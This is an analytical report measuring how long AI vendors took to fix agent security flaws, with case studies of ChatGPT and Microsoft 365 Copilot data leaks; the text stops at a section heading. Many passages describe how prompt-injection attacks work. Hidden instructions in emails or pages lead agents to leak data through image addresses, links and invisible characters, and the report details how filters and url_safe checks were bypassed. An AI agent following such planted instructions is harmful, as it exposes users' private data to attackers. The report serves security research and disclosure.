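# Measuring the lag between AI agent feature launches and security fixes

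## What counts as a launch, a flaw and a fix

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read outside content and take actions such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page, editing a file or sending a message. AI companies have released many such products since 2023, together with plugins and connectors that link them to other services. Security researchers keep finding flaws in these products, often after release. The companies fix some flaws within days, others after months, and some not at all. The delay matters because users are at risk until a flaw is fixed. It is hard to measure because two careful people can report lags of ten days and two hundred days for the same flaw if they measure between different events.

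### Agents and prompt injection

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a user's goals with the help of external tools. A chatbot without tools only returns text, so a bad answer does harm only when a person acts on it. An agent's output can trigger actions directly, so the same bad text can lead it to forward an email or delete a file. Products often gain these abilities one feature at a time. A chatbot becomes an agent when its maker lets it open links or read a calendar, so the launch that matters is usually that of the feature, which may come long after the product's.

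Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that a language model treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the page the user wants summarised as one sequence, and has no reliable way to rank sentences by where they came from. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), a software developer who collects such cases on a blog, recalls coining the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits the same mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into breaking its own rules. The Frontier Model Forum also counts malicious text typed by the user, which it calls "direct" prompt injection. A stranger who wants a user's data needs the indirect kind, which arrives in outside content.

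Willison's "trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. For example, a stranger could send an email with hidden instructions that direct an assistant managing the recipient's mailbox to gather sensitive messages and forward them. The theft needs all three capabilities. It would fail if the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, because it would not see the stranger's instructions, or if it could not send the messages out.

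An exfiltration channel is security researchers' term for any route by which private data can leave a system. Sending an email is an obvious one, but others are easy to overlook. For example, when an app automatically loads an image from a web address, the request for the image can carry data to whoever runs the server.

Willison listed 14 products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025. He wrote that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by locking down the channel used for the theft. The models remained vulnerable to planted instructions. The essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that calling the flaw "fixed" misleads defenders, because prompt injection cannot be fixed and another prompt will often work on the same day the vendor blocks the last one. It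 argues that researchers should share malicious prompts publicly at once, as they do with malware, and reserve private disclosure for faults in an agent's architecture.

If that is right, a launch-to-fix lag for "prompt injection" as a whole has no end date. But Willison's observation points to a fix that can be dated, since a company that stops an app from loading images from arbitrary addresses does so on a particular day. It therefore makes sense to measure the lag for each specific path between untrusted content and harm that the vendor could close. This is narrower than the definition in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), where a flaw is any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. That definition suits a reporting scheme for biased or unreliable models, but it would leave most fixes without a date.

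### Reports, deadlines and public notices

A researcher who finds a flaw can publish it immediately, which is called full disclosure, or resolve it privately with the vendor. The usual practice today is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor gets time to fix it, and publication follows. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) reserves the term for cases in which an intermediary helps the two sides, but most policies use it whether or not there is an intermediary. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, often acts as one. Before fixing the flaw, the vendor has to confirm that it is real and rank it against others, which CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats as a separate phase.

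Security researchers began setting disclosure deadlines because vendors were slow to fix flaws without them. For over a decade, researchers at Google had let vendors set the timetable, and many fixes took more than six months (Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, then gave vendors 90 days to release a patch before it published the details. By July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch available. Under its *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 until November 2026, the team published details 30 days after any patch that met the deadline, so a flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77. The other customary deadline is 120 days, which is the limit in the *Disclosure Policy* of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro. The programme had earlier allowed 180 days, according to Gorenc (2022) in *New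 Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*. It gives vendors 30, 60 or 90 days when a flaw stems from a faulty earlier patch.

Shorter deadlines are now replacing both customs. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero will publish nearly every flaw a fixed number of days after the report: 90 at first, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's window for flaws it finds in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Both organisations made the change because, they say, AI systems now find flaws so quickly that an attacker may well find the same one during the embargo. All these deadlines run from the report, so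 they do not shorten the months between a launch and the first report, which can be the longest stretch.

Many vendors also run bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for reports. Platforms such as HackerOne run these programmes for vendors, whereas the Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and passes them on, as TechTarget describes. A programme's terms can affect what outsiders later learn about dates. In July 2026, the US agencies CISA and NSA and foreign partners advised companies to avoid blanket disclosure restrictions and to state their embargo periods, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

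Public notice of a flaw usually comes in an advisory, which describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. The advisory often includes a CVE number, a public identifier that scanners and security teams use to track a single vulnerability. More than 400 organisations are authorised to assign these numbers. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* lists software suppliers, researchers and bug bounty providers among them, so a vendor often decides whether its own flaw gets a number. Someone may reserve a number weeks before the record contains any details, so the reservation date is not evidence that users knew about the flaw.

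The CVE system developed around installed products, which need an update on the user's machine. It suits hosted products less well, because the vendor fixes them on its own servers and the customer has nothing to do. Microsoft (2024) began issuing CVEs for flaws in hosted products, with a tag that marks the affected service as exclusively hosted. Microsoft interpreted the new CVE rules as encouraging CVEs for significant flaws whether or not customers must act. Under that reading, CVEs are encouraged but not required, so vendors can still make silent fixes, meaning security fixes shipped without an advisory or a CVE.

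### Seven events and the lags between them

An invented case shows how much the measured lag depends on which events count as the launch, the flaw and the fix. A company launches a desktop assistant that reads mail and displays images from any address. A researcher finds that a planted email can use those images to leak messages. The company blocks the image address in the researcher's report. It then learns that other addresses work equally well, and ships a new version of the app that loads no outside images.

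| Event | Meaning | Date | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | The feature first becomes publicly available | 1 March | 0 |
| Discovery | Someone first finds the flaw | 10 July | 131 |
| Report | The vendor first receives a report | 14 July | 135 |
| First mitigation | The first change that blocks the reported attack, even if variants still work | 24 July | 145 |
| Complete fix | A change that closes the path, variants included | 12 September | 195 |
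| Public notice | The first public statement that tells users a security flaw existed | 2 October | 215 |
| Installation | A given user installs the fixed version | 20 October | 233 |

Each lag is the time between two of these days. Two of the lags end in a fix, which can mean either the first mitigation or the complete fix, and a figure for these lags is of little use unless readers know which is meant.

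| Lag | From | To | Days in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-to-fix | Launch | Fix | 145 to first mitigation, 195 to complete fix |
| Report-to-fix | Report | Fix | 10 to first mitigation, 60 to complete fix |
| Notice | Fix | Public notice | 70 from first mitigation, 20 from complete fix |
| Adoption | Release of the fix | Installation | 38 |

The company can truthfully announce that it responded in 10 days, and the researcher can complain of 60, while the customer was exposed for 233. The 195 days from launch to complete fix consist of 131 days before anyone found the flaw, 4 in which the researcher wrote it up, and 60 in which the company worked on it. Report-to-fix lag therefore gives some indication of how fast a vendor reacts, while launch-to-fix lag depends heavily on when somebody looked and how well the company tested before release. A popular product that attracts many researchers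 may have a shorter launch-to-fix lag than an obscure one with worse engineering.

Launch-to-fix lag applies only to flaws present since the launch. If an update in May had introduced the image loading, a count from 1 March would have included two months in which the flaw did not exist. A notice lag can be negative, because a researcher who loses patience may publish before any fix exists.

### How studies of ordinary software divide the lifecycle

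Researchers studying open-source packages have faced the same choices for longer. In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*, Heng, Ma and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 312 of 735 Java-related CVEs and followed more than 3,000 links by hand to date three key actions: discovery, fix release and disclosure. For one flaw, in the Apache James mail server, they list six dated events. An empty CVE record appeared in early August 2017. The fixed version reached the package site Maven on 19 October, and Apache announced it late that evening. A second security notice and a GitHub release followed on 20 October, and the CVE record got its description later that day. These six events fall into four categories, because the fix and the vendor's disclosure each occur twice. Whether the fix came before or after the first announcement depends on which site is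 used to date it, since it reached Maven before the announcement and GitHub several hours after.

A fix came before disclosure in 268 of the 312 cases (86%), and disclosure came first in 19. Where the vendor handled both and fixed first, disclosure followed an average of 17 days later, and at most 632 days later. The 86% depends partly on an assumption, because Heng and colleagues treated the fix as coming first when a page gave a date without a time, unless the vendor indicated otherwise.

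Unlike the seven events above, the Java lifecycle does not include a launch or installation by users. It also has no separate stage for a partial fix, even though the paper opens with an example of one. Apache's first fix for the Log4j flaw of December 2021 was incomplete, and about 18,560 packages had to update twice. The paper's evidence on reports of flaws is also limited, because only 42 vendor announcements included a clear timeline of steps such as notifying the vendor.

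CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* uses a different set of six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have deployed it, the public knows about the flaw, an exploit is public, and someone observes attacks. The model includes the last two because outsiders can often observe them, whereas an exploit is hard to observe while attackers keep it private. CERT/CC separates a ready fix from a deployed one because vendors of hosted software can deploy a fix without telling anybody. The model assumes the flaw already exists, so it leaves out the flaw's origin. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) provides a precedent for including the origin. It measures a flaw's life from the release of the first vulnerable version to the release of the patch, much as launch-to-fix lag does.

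At the other end of the lag, installing a fix can take longer than all the earlier stages combined. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 CVEs in Maven packages into the projects that depend on them. Among the 1,677 adoptions with known dates, the median delay after the fixed release was 10.4 days where a tool proposed version updates automatically and 110.6 days where projects did not use the tool. The comparison is observational, and better-run projects may be more likely to use such tools. The paper also defines "silent fix" differently from the definition above, as a code change that gives no hint of a vulnerability, and every flaw in its data has a CVE.

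Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, writes that a flaw is fixed for users only when they have installed the update. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so Silvanovich treats the time from patch to exploitation as roughly zero, which makes a long adoption lag more dangerous than it used to be. CERT/CC acknowledges that deployment is gradual, with each machine on its own schedule. Installation therefore has no single date, and an adoption lag has to be measured for one user or as a median.

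### Why agents are harder to date

Agent features often lack the numbered, timestamped versions that Java packages have, so even their launch can be hard to date. Companies open features first to invited testers, then to some paying subscribers as a preview, then to everyone, sometimes country by country. Suppose the invented company had let subscribers try its assistant on 1 February. Its launch-to-fix lag, measured to the complete fix, would be 223 days from the preview or 195 from general release. Subscribers in a preview expose real mailboxes, which is a reason to count from the earlier date, but far fewer people are at risk then. Researchers who report a lag therefore have to state which stage they count from.

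The end of the interval is often harder to date than the start. When a vendor repairs a hosted product, outsiders see no new version number. Unless the vendor gives a date, the best evidence is usually a researcher's note that the attack worked on one day and failed on a later one, so the fix came between the two. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero has always found it somewhat unclear whether a bug is fixed, particularly in code that vendors do not ship to users, and that settling the question could take several exchanges per report. Under the new policy, the team will still track fixes, but publication no longer depends on them.

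Fixes are harder to confirm in agents than in ordinary hosted software, because a reported attack can stop working without anyone repairing the path it used. The company may replace the model behind the product, and the new model may ignore a planted instruction that the old one followed. A later model or a reworded instruction may make the attack work again. Even if the model has not changed, one failed attempt to repeat the attack proves little, because the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs.

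The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, such as a rule outside the model that blocks it from contacting unknown addresses, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions. A deterministic control can close an attack path on a definite day, whereas a probabilistic one only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Willison notes that sellers of such classifiers often advertise that they stop 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If one attempt in twenty gets through and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes twenty attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. A classifier that reliably stops the reported message can count as a first mitigation but not as a complete fix, so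 it is useful to record both its date and the success rate that remains.

### Which cases qualify

The comparison of lags includes a case if public sources give the launch date of the feature that contains the flaw, the date the flaw was reported or disclosed, and either the date of the vendor's response or documentation that the vendor didn't respond. A case with a disclosure date but no report date can only be used to measure the lag from launch to fix, because outsiders can't tell how long the vendor knew about the flaw.

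If a vendor says that a behaviour is intended or that it will not be changed, that counts as a response. In such cases, Project Zero makes the technical details public and marks the issue "WontFix". Flaws still open when data collection ends stay in the sample as censored cases, for which only a minimum lag is known. The selection rule biases the sample towards companies that publish dates and products that researchers like to test. For each date, the vendor's or the finder's own page takes precedence over press coverage. If the vendor and the finder disagree, both dates are kept and the lag is recorded as a range.

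## ChatGPT: data leaks through links and images, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT can show images in its replies. The model writes the image's web address in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and the user's browser fetches the image automatically. If a planted instruction leads the model to include an image from an attacker's server and add a summary of the conversation to its address, the attacker can read the summary in the server's log. The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the user notices nothing.

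OpenAI learned in April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through links and images, and first restricted this that December. Researchers were still finding variants in 2026, by which time new features had exposed far more private data to such leaks.

### Plugins and the first report

OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). They connected the chatbot to services such as Expedia and Instacart, and one let it browse the web. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, reported that testers posing as attackers had found ways to use unprotected plugins for prompt injection and fraudulent emails. OpenAI therefore opened access gradually, first to a selected group and in May to all subscribers of its paid Plus plan.

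Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found the image leak at the end of March. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an attack in which a malicious website adds an instruction to text the user copies, and the user unwittingly pastes it into ChatGPT. Samoilenko acknowledged that the attack sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers varied. It leaked earlier prompts and code fairly easily, but passwords and keys only with great difficulty. The attack worked on the version of 14 March, so the image loading was older than the plugins. Willison (2023) publicised it on 14 April.

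Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found the flaw independently and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. With plugins, an attacker no longer needed the user to paste anything, because a plugin could fetch a web page that contained the instruction. When Rehberger pointed this out, OpenAI replied that loading images was a feature and that it planned no changes, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*.

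By 19 May, Rehberger had demonstrated an attack that reached private email. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes how it worked. One plugin opened a web page with planted instructions, a second fetched the user's latest emails from Gmail, and the first then sent the data out by opening another address. Blocking images would not have stopped this leak, because it used a link.

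ChatGPT gained more features while the image channel stayed open. In Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, Rehberger showed that plugins that create documents or videos made larger thefts practical. A planted instruction could make such a plugin save the whole conversation to a file, so the image address had to carry only the link to that file. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft on 23 September and received an automated response.

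In November, OpenAI let paying users build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. SecurityWeek reported that on 12 December Rehberger published a demonstration called "The Thief". This custom GPT offered a game of tic-tac-toe, asked players for their email address and password, and sent both to an outside server. OpenAI began restricting images within nine days.

### Three fixes for the same flaw

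Microsoft's Bing Chat loaded images in the same way, and Rehberger had reported that flaw a day before he wrote to OpenAI. Anthropic's chatbot Claude had the same flaw. The three companies' response times differed widely.

| Product | Report | First mitigation | Report-to-fix lag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023, or May | 68 days, or 23 to 53 | Images load only from a few Microsoft addresses |
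| Claude | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 14 days | Images load only when the user clicks |
| ChatGPT, web app only | 9 April 2023 | 12 to 21 December 2023 | 247 to 256 days | A server judges each address before the image loads |

Rehberger's posts give different dates for Microsoft's fix. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, he wrote that Microsoft notified him of the fix on 15 June. Almost three years later, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he placed it in May. Both dates could be right if Microsoft changed the product in May and told him in June. On either date, OpenAI took more than three and a half times as long. OpenAI's figure is a range because the mitigation came after "The Thief" was published and by 21 December, when Willison (2023) wrote about the new check in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. The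 lag from the launch of plugins to this first mitigation was 264 to 273 days.

At least part of Microsoft's fix was a Content Security Policy, a list that tells the browser where a page may load content from. Bing Chat's list allowed images from four Bing addresses, and the browser blocked images from anywhere else, whatever the model had written. Anyone could inspect the list, so researchers could see what Microsoft had blocked. Such a list does not block every leak, and researchers later found others in Microsoft's Copilot products. In Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Rehberger described Anthropic's fix, which put a "Show Image" button in front of each picture.

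OpenAI continued to allow images from outside addresses. Before displaying one, the web app ran a check called url_safe, which sent the image's address to an OpenAI server to be classified as safe or unsafe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Willison called the approach "half-baked" compared with blocking all external images, and predicted that attackers would find ways to hide data in addresses that passed.

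### The weaknesses of url_safe

Rehberger found one such way on the day he noticed the check. He set up 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them loaded. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* showed that a planted instruction could make ChatGPT use addresses like these to spell out private text one character at a time. The leak was slow and easier to notice than the original, but the model never had to write private data into an address.

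*From ChatBot To SpyBot*, by the security company Imperva, helps explain why this worked. Imperva tested an early version of url_safe and concluded that it mainly checked whether the address already appeared in the text of the conversation. The model could not have just invented such an address to carry data. But an attacker can place a full set of addresses in the conversation beforehand and have the model leak data by choosing among them. Imperva still judged that stealing large amounts of data undetected had become much harder.

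The check also trusted certain domains, some of which let outsiders receive data. In October 2024, Rehberger reported several bypasses to OpenAI. One used Microsoft's cloud storage, where any customer can rent space and read the log of incoming requests. The security company Tenable found that url_safe always accepted addresses at bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that forward visitors to the actual sites, so an attacker's site could pass the check once Bing had indexed it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) records that OpenAI acknowledged the report on 10 December 2024. Tenable then asked for an update six times, the last on 4 March 2025, and published with the flaw unresolved. At that stage, the case was censored, with a minimum lag of 84 days.

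The cloud storage bypass lasted longer. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* dates its publication to 1 August 2025, about ten months after the report. By then ChatGPT was giving the model details of the user's recent conversations, so the bypass exposed past chats as well as the current one. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger asked OpenAI about the fix several times in the month before publication but got no update.

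Around August 2025, OpenAI strengthened url_safe, which stopped the attacks Rehberger had presented. The date the Bing route closed is less clear. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven flaws and attack techniques and reports that OpenAI had fixed some of them. Several still worked in ChatGPT 5, including an attack that used the Bing bypass, but Tenable did not say when it ran the tests.

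### Flaws that arrived with later features

The table gives the dates for three flaws that combined an old channel with a new feature.

| Flaw | Launch of feature | Report | Fix | Report-to-fix lag | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | February 2024 | June 2024 | September 2024 | 63 to 111 days | 20 September 2024 |
| ShadowLeak | February 2025 | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks | 18 September 2025 |
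| ZombieAgent | Connectors in beta, then general release in December 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days | 8 January 2026 |

Memory lets ChatGPT carry information from one chat to the next. OpenAI introduced it in February 2024 and rolled it out widely that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security one. In June, he submitted a demonstration in which a planted memory made the Mac app send every later message and reply to an outside server, so a single visit to a malicious page could compromise all future chats.

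The theft worked because each app had to call url_safe itself. In December 2023 only the web app did so, and Rehberger had warned that the iPhone app was still vulnerable. OpenAI then released Mac and Android apps with the same flaw, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The September fix stopped leaks through images on the Mac once users had installed the update. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* dates the iPhone fix to the same month, about 17 months after the original report. A web page could still plant memories, and Rehberger used this with later url_safe bypasses to make ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a website.

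Deep research, launched in February 2025, is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour searching sources and writing a report. Users can let it read their Gmail. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, showed that one email with hidden instructions could make the agent find personal details in the mailbox and send them out by opening a web address. The agent refused the first versions of the email, but Radware eventually reached a 100% success rate in repeated tests.

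In ShadowLeak, the agent opened the address from OpenAI's own servers, without using an image, so the user saw nothing and an employer's network monitoring could not detect the request. Radware observed no restriction comparable to url_safe on the addresses the agent could open. OpenAI fixed the flaw without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. Customers apparently learned of it from Radware's findings, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* dates to 18 September, about six weeks after the fix. The launch-to-fix lag was around six months counting from the launch of deep research, and shorter if the Gmail connection came later.

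After the fix, ChatGPT would open addresses only as it had received them, without adding anything. Eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around this rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a malicious email that supplied a ready-made address for each character. ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening these addresses in sequence. Rehberger had demonstrated the same trick with images in December 2023.

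ZombieAgent also got past a safeguard for memory. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used connectors, the links to services such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and connectors afterwards. An attacker could use a shared file to plant an instruction in memory for ChatGPT to read the attacker's email before answering each message. Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bug bounty programme, reproduced the findings on 30 September, and the fix came 77 days later.

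OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed them, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026). Connectors left beta the same month, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The lag between launch and fix is therefore close to zero when counted from general release, although beta users had been exposed for at least 81 days.

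### OpenAI's rule for safe addresses

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI published a paper on the problem and a shorter explanation, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The company rejected lists of trusted sites because many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, which the Bing bypass had exploited, and because strict lists produce so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

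OpenAI's rule applies to the exact address instead. A crawler, a program that collects web pages as a search engine does, builds an index of public addresses without access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT may open an address automatically if it matches one in this index. Otherwise it looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. Rehberger adds that, as he understands it, ChatGPT also accepts addresses the user has typed into the chat.

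The rule works because an address recorded independently of a conversation is very unlikely to contain private details from that conversation. If a planted instruction makes ChatGPT add a user's name to an address, the resulting address will almost certainly not be in the index.

The choice of address can still carry information. An attacker who owns a website with 36 indexed pages can assign one page to each letter and digit. Each visit then reveals one character, or log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits, so a ten-character password takes ten visits. With 1,296 indexed pages, one for each pair of characters, five visits are enough. Rehberger writes that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its paper. He suggests preventing ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would hinder the method but not eliminate it.

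He also warns that a good check protects only the products whose developers use it. The phone apps and deep research had already had this problem, and newer products such as the browser ChatGPT Atlas add more places that need the check. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes another gap, in the page where developers review conversations from apps built on OpenAI's models. That page loaded images from outside addresses, so even if an app blocked a malicious reply, the data could still leak when the developer opened the log to investigate. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and was working on a fix on 22 January 2026, six days before it published the new rule.

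Permiso, also a security company, found in spring 2026 that ChatGPT still loaded some images from pages it had summarised. *ChatGPhish* showed that these images revealed the user's network address and when ChatGPT produced the summary. The images could also show a QR code leading to a phishing site. The demonstrations did not extract chat text, so they fall largely outside OpenAI's guarantee, which covers private data in the URL itself.

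OpenAI describes the rule as one layer of defence and the problem as continuing engineering work, "not a one-time fix". It has since released Lockdown Mode, an option that limits outgoing requests which could carry data to an attacker (Willison, 2026). We can therefore date the channel's first mitigation and several repairs, but not a complete fix.

### Why the first fix took so long

One explanation for the delay in 2023 is that OpenAI was slow to fix a flaw that was easy to fix. Rehberger argued at the time, in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, that a fix would have been simple in April and became harder as more plugins relied on image loading. Anthropic's two-week fix supports his argument. A "Show Image" button would have kept plugin images available while stopping the automatic leak. Microsoft's list is weaker evidence, because Bing Chat seems to have needed images only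 from Microsoft's own addresses, whereas ChatGPT's plugins displayed images from many outside companies.

The other explanation is that the flaw deserved a low priority until plugins and private data made it more serious. Samoilenko's version of the attack fits this view, since it depended on users pasting text carelessly and mostly exposed what they had typed. The published cases are also demonstrations by researchers, not thefts from real users, so the harm may have been small.

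But this explanation covers only a short part of the lag, and slow repair is the better explanation for 2023. Plugins were already available to some users when Rehberger sent his report, and OpenAI's testers had found that plugins enabled prompt injection. By 19 May, 40 days after the report, there was a public demonstration of email theft, and the lag continued for at least 207 more days. OpenAI had also said that it planned no fix.

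That argument is less convincing for the later flaws. The 2026 rule required an independent index of the public web, which is a much larger project than a button. But some of the later delay had little to do with engineering. OpenAI closed the first memory report as a model safety issue. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records that when Tenable tried to report a related memory flaw in December 2024, support staff repeatedly sent it to Bugcrowd, which Tenable said it could not use. PromptArmor's report reached Bugcrowd on 17 November 2025, and Bugcrowd closed it as "not applicable" after four rounds of questions. OpenAI had not seen the report, and reopened it 66 days after submission, once PromptArmor had published the flaw.

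## Microsoft Copilot: a series of data-leak reports, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for more than 80 products, and researchers have repeatedly found data leaks in two of them. Copilot Personal, the free consumer assistant that grew out of Bing Chat, runs at copilot.microsoft.com and comes with Windows and the Edge browser. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, answers questions by searching an employee's emails, files, meetings and Teams chats. The two products have different safeguards, so a fix for one does not necessarily protect the other.

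| Flaw | Report | First known fix | Report-to-fix lag | Publication | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft 365 Copilot** | | | | | |
| Hidden-character leak | 17 January 2024 | 16 May to 2 July 2024 | 120 to 167 days | 24 August 2024 | None named |
| EchoLeak | January 2025, day missing | May 2025, day missing; possibly April | 90 to 150 days to the May fix | 11 June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 |
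| Copirate 365 | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 days | After 13 April 2026, day missing | CVE-2026-24299 |
| SearchLeak | Missing | June 2026, day missing | Missing | 15 June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| ReLeak (three routes) | Missing | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | Missing | 3 December 2026 | Missing |
| **Copilot Personal** | | | | | |
| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 days | By 15 January 2026 | None named |
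| CoSnitch | December 2025, day missing | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 days | 18 August 2026 | CVE-2026-24301 |

The finders' accounts give no launch date for either product, and only the Copirate 365 account gives a rough date for the attacked feature. The launch-to-fix lag is therefore unknown for the other six cases, which can be compared only by report-to-fix lag.

### The hidden-character leak

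Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes characters that correspond to ordinary letters but do not appear on screen. On 17 January 2024, Rehberger reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could write them. The next day, Microsoft closed the report as low severity. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, he objected that the flaw would be serious as part of a longer attack, but got no response.

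On 10 February he submitted such an attack. Instructions in an email made Copilot search for other emails and hide their contents as invisible characters in a harmless-looking link. If the user clicked the link, the contents went to the attacker. Microsoft opened a case three days later.

Rehberger wanted to present the flaw at a conference in April, but held back when Microsoft asked for time until the end of May. On 16 May Microsoft was still working on a comprehensive fix. By 2 July his demonstration no longer worked and Copilot had stopped displaying links, but Microsoft did not answer when he asked what it had changed. The lag is therefore 120 to 167 days from the first report, or 96 to 143 days from the full demonstration.

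### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a start-up whose research team is now Cato AI Labs, spent about three months reverse-engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot before finding EchoLeak, a vulnerability that could be exploited without the user clicking anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how a single email got past four safeguards.

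A classifier meant to catch planted instructions missed the ones in the email, which were written as if to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. It then followed the instruction to put the most sensitive information it had into an image address. A filter removed outside images from Copilot's answers but missed one of the ways to write them in Markdown.

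The browser's Content Security Policy, its list of permitted addresses, should still have blocked the image, but it included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request, and the data left through that service. The email also contained an instruction not to cite it, so the employee could not see what had influenced Copilot's answer.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune that Microsoft's response time was "on the (very) high side". *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives the response time as five months, probably counting up to the announcement on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the fix on Microsoft's servers to May, between 90 and 150 days after the report.

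Accounts of the April attempt differ. Goldman reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further security issues around the flaw in May. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* instead describes a hotfix that was ready in April but delayed by the May findings. Goldman's version is stronger evidence because she interviewed Gruss, whose remarks TechSpot repeats. If Microsoft deployed a change in April that stopped the reported attack, the first mitigation came after 60 to 119 days.

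Neither article identifies the further problems. Aim had sent Microsoft several versions of the attack, and its write-up includes one that sent data out through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and one that used a link. A fix that blocked only the Teams route would have left both open, so the May findings may have been routes like these.

Gruss attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty and partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them. The first reason is less convincing, because Rehberger had shown Microsoft almost a year earlier that an email could make the same product search a mailbox and put the results in a link. Willison (2025) also called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The attack also ran through Microsoft Teams, so a full repair may have needed several product groups to act,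 which would help explain the delay.

Microsoft told Fortune that Aim's report had let it address the issue "before our customers were impacted". Ravia repeats Microsoft's assurance that no customers were affected, but also tells organisations that they were very likely at risk until recently. Both can be true, since a customer can be exposed to an attack that nobody carries out. Microsoft does not explain in its statement how it checked whether customers were affected.

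### Copirate 365 and Copilot's memory

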